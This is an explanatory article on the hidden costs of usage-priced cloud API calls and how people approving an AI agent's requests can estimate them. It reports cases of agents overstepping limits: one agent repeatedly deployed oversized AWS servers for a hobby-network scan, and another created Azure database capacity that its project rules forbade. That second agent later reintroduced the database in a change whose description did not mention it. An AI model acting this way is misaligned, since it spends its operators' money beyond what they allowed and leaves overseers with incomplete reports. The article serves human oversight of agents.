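# Hidden costs of cloud and usage-priced API calls, and how to approve them when an AI agent asks

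## Why an API request does not show what it will cost

An application programming interface (API) is the set of operations that one piece of software offers to other software, and an API call is a request for one of those operations. The call names the operation, such as "create server", and usually includes parameters that specify details such as the server's size and country. Cloud providers, which rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, sell nearly everything through APIs. A customer who has opened an account and either left a payment card or agreed to receive invoices can rent a thousand machines with a few lines of code. Many calls are free and others start a charge, but the wording of a call gives little indication of which kind it is.

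Until recently, people made most of these calls, either directly or through programs they had written themselves. AI agents now make them too. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling outside software, often many times in a row. Agent products commonly pause before a call that could have consequences and ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse it. The approver has to judge the cost from what the software shows on the screen.

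### A purchase with no parameters

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Shield Advanced, a service that defends websites against floods of hostile traffic. The reference page for the operation that starts a subscription, AWS's *CreateSubscription*, lists no parameters at all. In the Python programming language, as AWS's *create_subscription* sets it out, the whole request is `client.create_subscription()`, with nothing between the brackets. A successful call returns an empty response. On its price page AWS charges $3,000 a month for the subscription and requires a commitment of one year. For an organisation that does not already subscribe, the least the call can cost is therefore:

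12 months × $3,000 = $36,000

The subscription then renews every year by default, and turning renewal off requires a different operation. According to AWS's *UpdateSubscription*, the customer can change that setting only in the last 30 days of the subscription; trying earlier returns an error. An approver who allows the purchase in January therefore cannot have the agent turn off renewal in the same session. Someone has to do it eleven months later, after a reminder that AWS promises to send at least 30 days before the renewal date. If nobody does, the commitment grows to $72,000.

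The agent cannot reverse the purchase either. AWS still has a *delete_subscription* operation, but marks it as deprecated and warns that customers cannot delete a subscription before the year is complete. Customers who want to cancel have to contact AWS Support.

Someone who subscribes through the AWS website gets more warning, because AWS instructs them to read each term of the agreement and tick every box before subscribing. According to the same instructions, a new subscription protects nothing until the customer specifies which resources Shield Advanced should cover. An agent that made only this call would therefore commit its owner to $36,000 without adding any protection to the owner's website.

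### What the approver sees

Many agents connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The agent's software, called the client, fetches a list of tools from a program called an MCP server and passes it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a request with two main parts, the tool's name and its arguments (parameters). The server then runs the tool and returns a result.

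The July 2026 version of the standard, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives each tool definition a name, a description and the parameters it accepts, along with optional extras such as a display title and icons, but no field for a price. A tool's developer may mention the price in the description, but the standard does not require it. The standard does advise that a human should always be able to refuse a call, and that the client should show the user the inputs first. It recommends showing them to prevent data leaks rather than unwanted spending.

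The definition's optional annotations come closer to a warning. In a March post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained the four hints about behaviour that a tool's author can set: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat with the same arguments, and whether it deals with outside parties. None of them concerns money, and a purchase can look mild even when the author fills them in honestly. A tool that buys a subscription could fairly be labelled "not destructive", since it only adds something. Approvers would not have seen the label anyway, because at the time of the post no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

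People approving a request see only a short prompt. Anthropic's example from its coding agent, Claude Code, is a request to run some software tests. The prompt shows a brief description, the command, and a choice between yes, yes without asking again, and no. In that layout, a Shield Advanced purchase would appear as a few words of description above the command `aws shield create-subscription`. Developers who build their own approval step on Anthropic's software receive the tool's name and input, and decide how to present them. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* likewise asks users of the code editor Visual Studio Code to review the tool name and input parameters.

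The editor also lets an approver permanently allow all commands that begin with the same words, whatever their other arguments. Those arguments often determine the size of a purchase. In its "Allow all" setting, the editor runs every call without asking for approval.

Even the tool's name can be uninformative. AWS (2026) released its own MCP server for general use in May 2026. The server is free, but customers pay for the resources their agents use. Through a single tool, `call_aws`, an agent can run any of more than 15,000 AWS operations, according to the AWS news blog. The approver therefore sees the same tool name whether the agent asks to list some files or to buy a year's subscription, and a hint attached to the tool would have to cover both.

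A companion tool, `run_script`, executes a short Python program with access to AWS operations. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* suggests using it for parallel calls, multi-step workflows, and retries. Approving one script may therefore allow dozens of calls, and if the script contains a loop, the number may depend on data it fetches only after it starts running.

### Five things that set the price

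An API request contains some of the information needed to estimate its cost, such as the size of a server. Other information is missing, including the provider's prices, which can change while the request stays the same. For example, Shield Advanced subscribers used to pay nothing per request for AWS's web firewall on the resources they protected. AWS now charges them $0.15 per million requests above 50 billion a month.

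The cost also depends on how long the resource exists. A request to create a server normally gives its size and location but no deletion date, and the agent proposing the server may have no plan to delete it.

The cost also depends on how much the service is used. Besides the monthly fee, AWS charges Shield Advanced customers for data that leaves a protected resource. In its worked examples, the rate is $0.050 per gigabyte for a load balancer, which spreads visitors across several servers, and $0.025 for CloudFront, AWS's network for delivering web content. When the request is approved, nobody knows how many gigabytes visitors will download over the next year.

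The state of the account can affect the cost more than any of these factors. Two accounts may send identical requests and pay different amounts because one has used up its free allowance, has a negotiated discount, or belongs to a different usage tier, which sets how much an account may use or spend. AWS explains that one Shield Advanced subscription fee covers all the accounts that an organisation owns and pays for together, so the subscription call adds $3,000 a month when the first account makes it and no further subscription fee when a second account does. The accounts also share the 50 billion included requests, so one team's remaining allowance depends on the other teams' traffic. AWS also agrees private prices with some large customers, and these prices are not on any public list.

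Finally, a call may create other resources, or need them. AWS charges its ordinary fees for the load balancers and servers used with Shield Advanced, in addition to the subscription. A single call can also create many resources from a template, a file that describes them. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to AWS and asked it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent's template specified five large servers, plus load balancers and other components. The agent applied the template repeatedly, and AWS created duplicates. To price one of those calls, an approver would have had to open the template, price each item in it, and check whether an earlier copy was already running.

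### The general formula

These factors fit into one sum:

total = one-off fee + (hourly rate × hours) + (unit price × units) + committed payments − free allowances

Committed payments are what the customer owes under a commitment, a purchase that binds the account to pay for a fixed term even if the service goes unused. A free allowance is the value, at the unit price, of the quantity the provider does not charge for. If a call creates several resources, the approver needs the sum for each one.

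The terms roughly match the industry's billing categories. The FinOps Foundation, which focuses on managing cloud spending, publishes an open standard for billing data that separates one-time, recurring and usage-based charges. Microsoft's explanation of that standard describes cloud billing data as mostly usage, with an occasional purchase and perhaps credits, taxes and adjustments. An estimate made before approval can usually leave out credits and adjustments, but taxes may add a noticeable percentage.

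For Shield Advanced, the one-off and hourly terms are zero. Suppose an organisation subscribes for the first time and protects a load balancer that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a month. Over the year, it pays the committed $36,000 plus $600 for 12,000 gigabytes at $0.050 each, for a total of $36,600.

Shield Advanced includes 50 billion firewall requests a month, which a very busy site can exceed. If a site receives 60 billion, the extra 10 billion cost $1,500 at $0.15 per million, on top of the $3,000 monthly fee. The table compares how much the same empty request, together with the later calls that choose what to protect, can add to the first year's Shield Advanced bill. It excludes the ordinary fees for load balancers and CloudFront.

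| Situation | Added in the first year |
|---|---|
| Another account in the organisation already pays the fee; nothing new to protect | $0 |
| First subscription, nothing protected | $36,000 |
| First subscription, 1,000 gigabytes a month through CloudFront | $36,300 |
| First subscription, 1,000 gigabytes a month through a load balancer | $36,600 |
| First subscription, 60 billion firewall requests a month, before data fees | $54,000 |

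### How usage becomes an invoice

It is hard for an approver to let a call through, look at the charge and stop if it is too high, because the provider does not normally work out the price while it handles the call. The provider first records usage, such as a server starting or a program reading a number of bytes. Later its billing system matches those records with the price list, applies the account's discounts and allowances, and adds the result to a running total. At the end of the billing period, usually a month, the provider issues an invoice or charges the stored card, though some providers charge the card earlier. The *FOCUS Glossary*, a summary of terms from the same billing standard, notes that the period's figures can change until it closes.

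On AWS, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data about a day later, InfoQ reports. A response without an error therefore means only that the operation worked. The operator of the DN42 agent learned the cost a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30.

The invoice may also go to someone other than the approver. AWS bills Shield Advanced to the account that pays for the whole organisation, even if that account has no subscription of its own. A developer could approve the call in a team's account and never see the $3,000 monthly fee, because the bill would go to the finance department.

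### Three kinds of charge

Calls that cost money fall into three groups, and the approver has to find out something different for each. Calls in the first group start a continuing charge, which accrues over time after the call has finished. They typically provision (create) a cloud resource, such as a server or database, that exists until someone deletes it and is charged for whether or not anyone uses it. The hourly rate is easy to look up, but the approver has to find out how many hours the resource will exist.

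Another group of calls changes what the provider can charge the account in future. They turn on a paid service, move the account to a higher usage tier or, like `CreateSubscription`, enter a commitment. Some cost nothing on the day they are made. The approver needs the terms of sale for these calls, since a commitment can continue despite later attempts to limit spending. Google Cloud's announcement of limits that block further use of a service, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026), notes that fixed commitment fees continue after a limit has taken effect.

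A metered call is one that the provider charges for by quantity, such as the number of requests or bytes read. Providers of language models charge by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. An approver cannot reliably judge the quantity from the length of the text they read. Nambi warns that a five-word prompt can set off complex operations and run up significant costs. An agent may also make the same call hundreds of times, so a price that would look trivial for one request can add up.

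## Recognising calls that start a continuing charge

Cloud providers charge by the hour for things they have to keep ready for one customer. For example, AWS charges for a server from the moment it launches until someone stops or terminates it, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. AWS's *Amazon VPC* also lists an hourly charge for a public internet address dedicated to one customer's resource, but no charge for the addresses that AWS's storage service shares among customers.

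An approver can therefore start by asking what will remain after the call finishes. If the provider will still be holding a machine, an address or some capacity for the account, it will probably keep charging until another call removes that resource.

An operation whose name includes a word such as create, launch, deploy, allocate or reserve usually provisions a resource, but some names are less obvious. AWS's operation for launching servers is `RunInstances`, which sounds like running something on a server that already exists. A call that changes an existing resource can also start a charge. For example, raising a group of servers from two to twenty costs as much as creating eighteen new ones.

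Other "create" calls cost nothing until a later call completes the setup. Microsoft Azure makes no hourly charge for its standard load balancer until the customer configures rules for it. Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) hosts AI models and serves them through endpoints, which are addresses where programs send requests. A user of Google's developer forum reports in *Vertex AI Endpoint with no deployed model* that an empty endpoint is free. An approver who looked up the price of creating either resource would find zero, and might then approve the change that starts the charge because it looks minor.

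### What the main resources cost

The price of a server depends mostly on its type, which the request gives as a short code. In AWS's codes, the part after the dot is the size. AWS lists the m8g.medium with one virtual processor and the m8g.12xlarge with 48. The m8gd.12xlarge, a similar machine that also has 48, cost $2.7677 an hour in June 2026, according to *AWS m8gd.12xlarge Price* on Holori, a site that tracks cloud prices. That is about $2,000 a month.

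Servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, cost far more. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists an AWS server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs at $55.04 an hour, as of April 2026. Rojas (2026) writes in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000* that leaving such a machine idle over a long weekend costs close to $4,000. Three full days at Holori's rate come to $3,962.88.

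On Google Cloud, a GPU can appear in the request as a separate item. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the T4, an older model, at $0.35 an hour and the V100 at $2.48. Both prices are on top of the price of the machine, so eight V100s add $19.84 an hour. Other machines include GPUs, and the number of GPUs is part of the machine's name. Under its flexible-start pricing, Google Cloud charges $2 an hour for an a2-highgpu-1g and $16 for an a2-highgpu-8g, though the names differ by only one digit.

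A request can also reserve capacity without starting a server. AWS charges its ordinary hourly price (the on-demand rate) for an unused reservation, so reserving the eight-GPU server costs $55.04 an hour even if nobody launches it. If several teams share a reservation, Rojas explains, the team that owns it pays for the part nobody uses. AWS also sells advance bookings of GPU servers, and it raised their price by about 15% in January 2026 and about 20% in July, or roughly 38% in all. An agent that quotes a price from its training data could therefore be quite wrong.

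Database services may also charge for capacity. A company that reserves twenty database servers on AWS and runs fifteen pays for all twenty. Microsoft's Cosmos DB sells capacity in request units per second (RU/s), a measure of how much reading and writing the database can do. According to *AI School Fees*, by the developer Khan (2026), the free tier covers 1,000 RU/s. A container, roughly Cosmos DB's equivalent of a table, needs at least 400 RU/s if it has its own capacity. The customer pays for the capacity they set, even if no program ever queries the database.

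The network parts around a server are cheaper and easier to overlook. AWS charges for each hour or part of an hour that a load balancer runs, plus a fee based on traffic. CostBench's *All AWS Elastic Load Balancing (ALB/NLB) Plans & Pricing* puts the hourly charge at $0.0225 in the eastern United States. A network gateway, which lets servers without public addresses reach the internet, costs $0.045 an hour plus $0.045 for each gigabyte it handles. A public address costs $0.005 an hour, whether or not anything uses it.

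The table shows what some of these resources cost if an agent creates them and nobody deletes them for 30 days. It leaves out charges for traffic.

| Resource on AWS | Per hour | 30 days | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 GPUs | $55.04 | $39,628.80 | Holori |
| Server with 48 processors (m8gd.12xlarge) | $2.7677 | $1,992.74 | Holori |
| Network gateway in three zones | $0.135 | $97.20 | AWS |
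| Network gateway in one zone | $0.045 | $32.40 | AWS |
| Load balancer | $0.0225 | $16.20 | CostBench |
| Public address | $0.005 | $3.60 | AWS |

Model endpoints are especially confusing because many people only know AI models that charge by the token. A customer who deploys their own model to an endpoint rents the machine that runs it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing*, the charge for a model trained with Google's automated tools applies "even if no prediction is made" and continues until the customer undeploys the model. AWS also charges for each hour that the server behind an endpoint runs.

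In the forum thread *Vertex AI AutoML Endpoint Cost Optimisation for Idle State*, a Google customer reported paying about £25 a day, or £750 a month, for an image-recognition model that was answering no requests. Taking the model down between uses was impractical because each redeployment took at least ten minutes. The course notes *Resource Management & Monitoring on Vertex AI (GCP)* list endpoints left deployed and notebooks (servers for interactive programming) left running as the most common causes of surprise bills in education and research. Another customer posted *Unexpected Vertex AI charges (£900+)* after receiving a £925 bill for March 2026. This customer had not known that an endpoint could cost money without active use, though it is unclear whether an endpoint caused the bill.

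### Defaults the agent never set

When a request leaves out a parameter, the provider fills in a default value. The approver sees only the parameters the agent set, not the defaults or the charges they add.

A server launched in an AWS account's default network comes with a public address, which adds $3.60 a month. Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, is free, but AWS charges for the monitoring it turns on for every server Auto Scaling launches. When a customer creates a model endpoint, AWS attaches a disk to most types of server behind it and charges for the storage.

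The number of zones can also multiply the charge. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. It charges for a regional network gateway in each zone where the gateway operates, and the number of zones can change with the customer's workload. An approver who sees a request for one gateway may therefore be approving charges for three.

On a single server, extras like these cost a few cents an hour, but they add up when a request covers many servers. Public addresses for a hundred servers cost $360 a month. An option that the agent did set can also be easy to miss. For example, turning on SEV-SNP, a security feature of some AMD processors, adds 10% to a server's hourly rate.

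### One template, many resources

AWS CloudFormation builds resources from a template. Its `CreateStack` operation creates a stack, which is the set of resources that one template produces. The request needs little more than the stack's name and the template's location. To see the types and numbers of servers, the approver has to open the template separately.

An approver reading a template should look for anything that increases the number of resources it creates. A resource may have a count, a template may include other templates, and an Auto Scaling group has a maximum size that may be far above its starting size. It is safer to price the maximum, because the group can grow without another request. Some AWS services also create resources in the customer's network. AWS lists its managed database service and its service for running containers (packaged applications) among those that can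 create resources with public addresses, and each address costs $0.005 an hour.

Scripts that contain loops raise the same problem, and the approver may see nothing but the script's filename.

### Retries and duplicates

An operation is idempotent if making the same call several times has no more effect than making it once. Deleting a particular server is idempotent, since on the second attempt there is nothing left to delete. Creating a server usually is not, because each successful call creates another one.

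Suppose an agent requests the eight-GPU server and the connection drops before the response arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the request failed or only the response was lost. If it tries again and both requests succeed, the account pays $110.08 an hour for two servers. The agent has only the second server's identifier, so when it cleans up at the end of the task, it will delete that one and may leave the first running.

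Many providers let the caller attach a unique identifier to a request to prevent this. If a second request has the same identifier, the provider returns the result of the first and creates nothing new. This works only if the agent reuses the identifier when it retries. An agent that restarts its plan may well generate a new identifier, and the provider will then treat the call as a new order.

Names can serve the same purpose. A `createIfNotExists` call creates a database only if none with that name exists, so running it twice still leaves one database. But if someone deletes the database to save money, the next run creates it again. Applying a template again usually updates the existing resources if the name is the same and creates a second set if the name is new. When an agent repeats a request, the approver should compare the names.

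### What remains after deletion

Deleting a server may leave behind disks that still cost money. *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*, an article by Control Cloud, a vendor of cloud management software, explains that when a customer terminates an AWS server, AWS deletes the disk that the server started from. It keeps any data disks that the customer attached later and continues to charge for them. The usual type of disk costs $0.08 per gigabyte a month for its full size, however little it holds, so a forgotten 500-gigabyte disk costs $40 a month. In November 2026, AWS announced a type of disk for which it charges only for the data stored, but a leftover disk of that type still costs money if it holds data.

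Saved copies of disks, called snapshots, also remain after the customer terminates the server. So do public addresses that the customer has reserved, which cost the same $0.005 an hour until someone releases them. AWS also charges $0.015 an hour for each traffic mirroring session, which copies a server's network traffic for inspection. It warns that this charge continues after the server is terminated, until the customer deletes the session itself.

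Agents may also offer to stop a server, which ends AWS's hourly charge for the machine but leaves its disks and any reserved address in place. Cleanup rules differ by resource. For example, deleting a model endpoint on AWS also deletes the servers behind it, according to AWS's *Clean up Amazon SageMaker notebook instance resources*.

An owner may look for the resource that is still running up charges and not find it. In September 2025, a Google customer reported in the forum thread *I am experiencing unexpected billing charges on my project* that charges for an H100 were still rising every hour, even though the customer had undeployed the model from every endpoint and checked several regions for other running jobs. The post does not identify the cause.

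### The DN42 scan

The agent that tried to scan the hobbyist network DN42 repeatedly deployed an oversized template. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog post by DN42 participant Lan Tian (2026), is the main account. DN42's members connect their computers using the same technology that links large networks on the internet, mostly to learn how it works. On 9 May 2026, a user called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registrations. The user claimed to be a friendly AI agent whose owner had asked it to join the network and index it. The owner had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire.

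The agent asked an administrator to do the registration for it, because its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request. Some of them worried in the network's chat channel that building an index would involve port scanning, which means contacting addresses to find out which services respond.

For the scan, the agent decided it needed five m8g.12xlarge servers, along with load balancers and some small programs that AWS runs on demand. InfoQ reports that the agent's stated aim was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Each server has a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, so one would have met the target, and five could have carried more than five times the target. Most DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers, and the community estimated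 that a $5-a-month server could have handled the scan.

Logan Kelly writes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the operator later blamed the cost on repeated deployments of the agent's CloudFormation template, which had duplicated the servers and other components. This is plausible, since five servers at the m8gd.12xlarge price would have cost only about $330 a day.

After about a day, the operator stopped the agent, writing that the cost was too high and that there were many charges on their card. About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. AWS later reduced the bill. According to InfoQ, the operator learned of the spending from the card charge, not from an AWS warning.

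All this rests on Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own statements. Kelly notes that the original request and the email are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. Some caution about the total is reasonable, because the operator reported it while asking for money and one member of the chat channel had suspected a scam from the start. Lan Tian's post also has a section titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data leaving the provider's network), so pranks by DN42 members may have added to the bill.

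An approver who had opened the template before the first deployment would have found five servers with 48 processors each. That was reason enough to question the request, even without knowing the price, because the job was to scan a hobby network. The later deployments should have been even easier to refuse, since the agent was asking for things it had already built. If the prompt showed only the command and the template's filename, the approver could not have seen the size of the servers there, but could still have noticed the same command appearing again. Someone who had clicked "yes, without asking again" the first time would not have seen the later requests.

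### The free database on Azure

The Cosmos DB case is smaller and involves code the agent wrote as well as resources it created. The account comes from one developer, Khan, who reconstructed events from the project's version history and published it in April 2026 without giving a total for the bill. Khan was building an internal business application and wanted to pay nothing for its database. The plan was for about ten containers in one database to share 400 to 600 RU/s, well within the free 1,000. The project's documents for the agent ruled out any Azure cost.

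On 7 February, Khan asked the agent to automate the setup. The agent wrote a script that created two databases in the cloud, one for the live application and one for development. Each had ten containers, and the script gave every container its own 400 RU/s:

2 databases × 10 containers × 400 RU/s = 8,000 RU/s

That was eight times the free allowance. Khan discovered the problem from Azure's billing alerts and documented the cleanup on 22 February, fifteen days after the agent wrote the script. Khan moved the data to a new database with shared capacity and deleted the old ones. On 28 February, Khan switched development from the cloud database to an emulator, a free program that imitates Cosmos DB on the developer's own computer.

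Three days later, while working on an unrelated feature, the agent rewrote the code that chose the database and made the development database an option again. Other scripts in the project used `createIfNotExists`, so the next person to run one with the development setting would have recreated the database Khan had removed.

According to the post's title, the agent burned through the budget twice, but Khan's table lists only a risk the second time. The live database had 600 RU/s and the development database would have added 400, for a total of exactly the 1,000 that Azure provides for free, so the second episode may have cost nothing. At the end of March, Khan changed the program to stop with an error if anything tries to use a development database in the cloud.

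In February, the command that created each container included `--throughput 400`. The warning sign was that the option was on the container commands, where it buys separate capacity for each container, and not on the command that creates the database, where Khan wanted it. Because a single 400 looks safe beside an allowance of 1,000, an approver would have had to know how Cosmos DB charges to notice the problem, or else count the containers and multiply. Someone approving the whole script would have seen only its name, `setup-cosmos.sh`.

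In March the agent edited a file in a change that added 3,425 lines across 30 files. Its description of the change mentioned fiscal years but not the database. The agent had not yet made a provisioning call that anyone could refuse, so code review was the only chance to catch the problem before a later script run. A reviewer could have searched the change for names of cloud databases and for calls that create resources.

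### A checklist for provisioning requests

1. What will still exist when the call has finished, and what does it cost per hour and per month?
2. How many will the call create? Open any template or script, and check counts, loops and maximum sizes.
3. Does the size suit the task? Compare the type code with the next size down.
4. Which parameters did the agent leave out, and do the defaults add addresses, disks, monitoring or extra zones?
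5. Has the agent made this request before? If so, check what already exists, and whether the new request reuses the same name or identifier.
6. Who will delete the resource, and on what date?
7. Which disks, snapshots, addresses or reservations will need deleting separately?

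## Recognising calls that open an account to new charges

Linking a payment card, enabling a service and turning on automatic renewal are all free, and may leave no new server or database to notice afterwards. The approver therefore learns little from looking up the price of these calls. It is more useful to ask what new charges the call would allow the provider to make.

Operation names containing words such as enable, link, upgrade, register, subscribe or purchase deserve a second look.

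### Linking a payment method

Programs use Google's Gemini models through the Gemini API. New accounts start on a free tier, which gives access to certain models up to a fixed rate. According to Google's *Billing*, a customer moves to a paid tier by linking a project (Google's unit for grouping an application's resources and keys) to a billing account. Many customers must also buy at least $10 of credit in advance.

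For a prepaid account, that credit is close to a spending limit. When the balance reaches zero, Google stops every key in every project linked to the billing account. The cut-off can come late and leave a negative balance, which Google deducts from the next purchase.

Auto-reload removes the spending limit that a prepaid balance provides. Google's example settings add $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. If an agent stuck in a loop spends $100 an hour, those settings buy about $2,400 of credit a day. Google offers a monthly limit on automatic purchases, but the customer has to set it. An approver should therefore treat turning on auto-reload as a bigger decision than buying $10 of credit, and ask for the monthly limit to be set in the same change.

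Google bills some accounts after use, so they have no prepaid balance to run out. It charges the card at the end of the month, or earlier if costs reach a threshold that depends on the account's usage tier.

Moving a project from one billing account to another can also raise the possible bill. The project takes on the new account's tier and spending limit. It keeps any spend cap of its own, but Google resets the amount counted against that cap to zero. A project that has used $450 of a $500 cap could therefore spend another $500 after the move.

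### Trials that turn into charges

A customer who opens their first Google Cloud billing account receives $300 of credit, which expires after 90 days. Once the credit runs out or expires, Google automatically charges further use to the customer's payment method.

The credit may run out long before the 90 days do. A server that costs $1 an hour uses up $300 in twelve and a half days, so a reminder set for day 89 would come about eleven weeks late. The approver needs to know the end date and how fast the proposed resources will use up the credit.

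The credit also may not cover the service the agent would call. Google has excluded the Gemini API from the trial since March 2026, so an agent relying on older information could tell the approver that the trial credit covers Gemini calls when Google will charge for them.

### Registrations that renew

AWS sells internet domain names through its Route 53 service. Most of a registration request is contact details, and the parameter that controls renewal, `AutoRenew`, is optional. AWS's *RegisterDomain* gives its default as true, so if the agent leaves it out, AWS renews the domain every year and charges the account each time.

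The number of years is easier to see, and it can multiply the price. It can range from one to ten, depending on the domain's ending. The same call creates a hosted zone, which holds the domain's address records. AWS charges a small monthly fee for it, and letting the domain expire does not delete the zone.

AWS says it emails a warning 45 days before a domain expires and renews most domains 35 days before. For a domain registered for one year on 5 December 2026, the warning would come on 21 October 2027 and the charge on 31 October, leaving ten days to stop the renewal. The warning goes to the registrant's email address, which the agent supplied in the original request. If the agent used a placeholder or an address nobody reads, nobody will see the warning, so the address is worth checking before approval, along with the renewal setting.

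An agent can also turn on automatic renewal later. AWS's *EnableDomainAutoRenew* request takes only one parameter, the domain name. The call adds nothing to the bill that day, but AWS will charge the account when the renewal falls due.

GoDaddy, another domain seller, separates the two kinds of renewal more clearly. Its *How to manage renewals* describes an automatic-renewal setting, which is free to change, and a manual renewal, which adds a registration period and charges the account immediately. The two requests look alike because both concern renewing the same domain.

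GoDaddy also publishes notes for agents. *Manage renewals* lists its operations as non-destructive, but warns that manual renewal spends real money and is not idempotent, meaning a repeated request could renew the domain again. If the connection fails, the agent should check the domain's expiry date before retrying.

### Commitments and paid seats

Shield Advanced is an unusual commitment because its price is the same for every first-time buyer. More often the customer chooses the size. With an AWS savings plan, for example, the customer promises to spend a fixed amount per hour for one or three years in return for lower rates. The request includes the hourly amount and an identifier for the offer, and the identifier determines the length of the term. An approver who sees a commitment of "10" may be looking at:

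$10 × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years = $262,800

A customer with a savings plan owes the committed amount even if it shuts down every server. The plan can still be a good purchase, because a company that was going to run the servers anyway pays less for them. The approver has to judge whether the company will still need the servers in three years, which an agent working on a single task is unlikely to know.

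The word "reserve" can refer to two different purchases. The capacity reservations described in the previous section are billed by the hour, and the customer can normally cancel them. A reserved instance is a discount that the customer buys for one or three years. The request to buy one contains an offer identifier and a quantity, so the approver has to look up the identifier to learn the server type, term and price.

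As of 2025, AWS let customers return a savings plan only within seven days of buying it and in the same calendar month, and only if the commitment was no more than $100 an hour. A customer who bought a plan on the last day of a month could therefore return it only that day. Customers could not cancel reserved instances, though they could offer some types for sale to other customers. These terms can change, so the approver should read the current ones before counting on a return.

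Software subscriptions often charge for each user, or seat, so adding a user may be a purchase. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, has an operation that buys a seat of its Copilot coding assistant for every member of a named team. The request gives the team's name but not its size, so the approver has to look up the number of members and multiply it by the price per seat. If the subscription renews, the extra seats renew too.

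### How Google Maps keys became Gemini keys

Enabling a service can also give existing credentials new powers. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and on Google Cloud it identifies the project to charge. For years, Google told website owners to put their Google Maps keys in their pages, where any visitor could read them. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, stated that such keys were not secrets.

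This advice stopped being safe when Google let the same keys work with Gemini. The security researcher Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how a key could change without its owner touching it:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it in a web page. By default, the key is unrestricted, which means that it works with every service enabled in the project.
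2. Perhaps years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea.
3. The old key now works with Gemini too. Google sends no warning to the developer who published it.
4. A stranger copies the key from the web page and uses Gemini at the owner's expense. The stranger may also be able to read files that the owner has uploaded to Gemini.

Leon works for Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials. Its researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys that gave access to Gemini. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers were able to use it to retrieve a list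 of Gemini models.

The count includes every exposed key, whether or not an attacker used it. It is probably well below the true number, since Common Crawl covers only part of the web and leaves out the code inside mobile apps. The security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*. Only some of those would have worked with Gemini, because the owner also had to enable Gemini in the same project.

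Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers showed it examples from Google's own websites.

Some customers say the change cost them thousands of dollars. Rod Danan runs Prentus, an interview-preparation company that uses Google Maps in its product. In *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), he says his Google bill had never exceeded $50 a month. In March 2026 Google emailed him that it was charging him $3,000. While he looked for the cause, it charged another $5,000. By the time he shut off the API, minutes later, the total was $10,138, almost all for generating videos and images. In a forum post, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another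 customer blamed a bill of about $19,000 on a Maps key created in 2018.

Google told Johnson that most such incidents happen because customers leak their keys, for example by publishing them with their code, and that the problem affects the whole industry. That probably explains many stolen keys, but it doesn't fit Danan's account, in which he published the key because he was following Google's instructions.

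The Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). New keys created in AI Studio, Google's website for developers using Gemini, are a different type that works only with Gemini by default. Google also scheduled the Gemini API to reject all keys of the older type, including restricted ones, from September 2026.

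These changes deal with the forgotten Maps key, but an approver still can't tell from a request to enable Gemini which keys will work with the service afterwards. The request contains little more than the project and the name of the service, which appears as "Generative Language API" or `generativelanguage.googleapis.com`. Even a request to create a Gemini key may enable the service, since Google requires the person creating the key to have permission to enable services.

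The simplest precaution is to have the agent use a new project with no old keys. If it must use an existing project, the approver can ask for a list of the project's keys that shows which services each key works with and where it is published. Leon advises starting with the oldest keys, because their owners are the most likely to have followed the earlier advice. The same check makes sense with other providers whenever a new service accepts credentials already in use.

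### Spending limits that rise by themselves

Google sets a monthly Gemini API spending limit for each billing account based on the account's usage tier. In July 2025, Google let customers who qualified for a higher tier request an upgrade. In 2026, it made upgrades automatic and relaxed the conditions for the second tier. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Tier | Condition in July 2025 | Condition in 2026 | Monthly limit in 2026 |
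|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billing account linked | Billing account linked | $250 |
| 2 | More than $250 spent, and 30 days since a payment | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | More than $1,000 spent, and 30 days since a payment | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

An account can reach the top tier without having used Gemini, because Google counts spending on all its cloud services. A business that pays $50 a month for Maps will have spent $1,000 after 20 months. If someone then enables Gemini, the monthly limit could be at least $20,000, or 400 times the usual bill.

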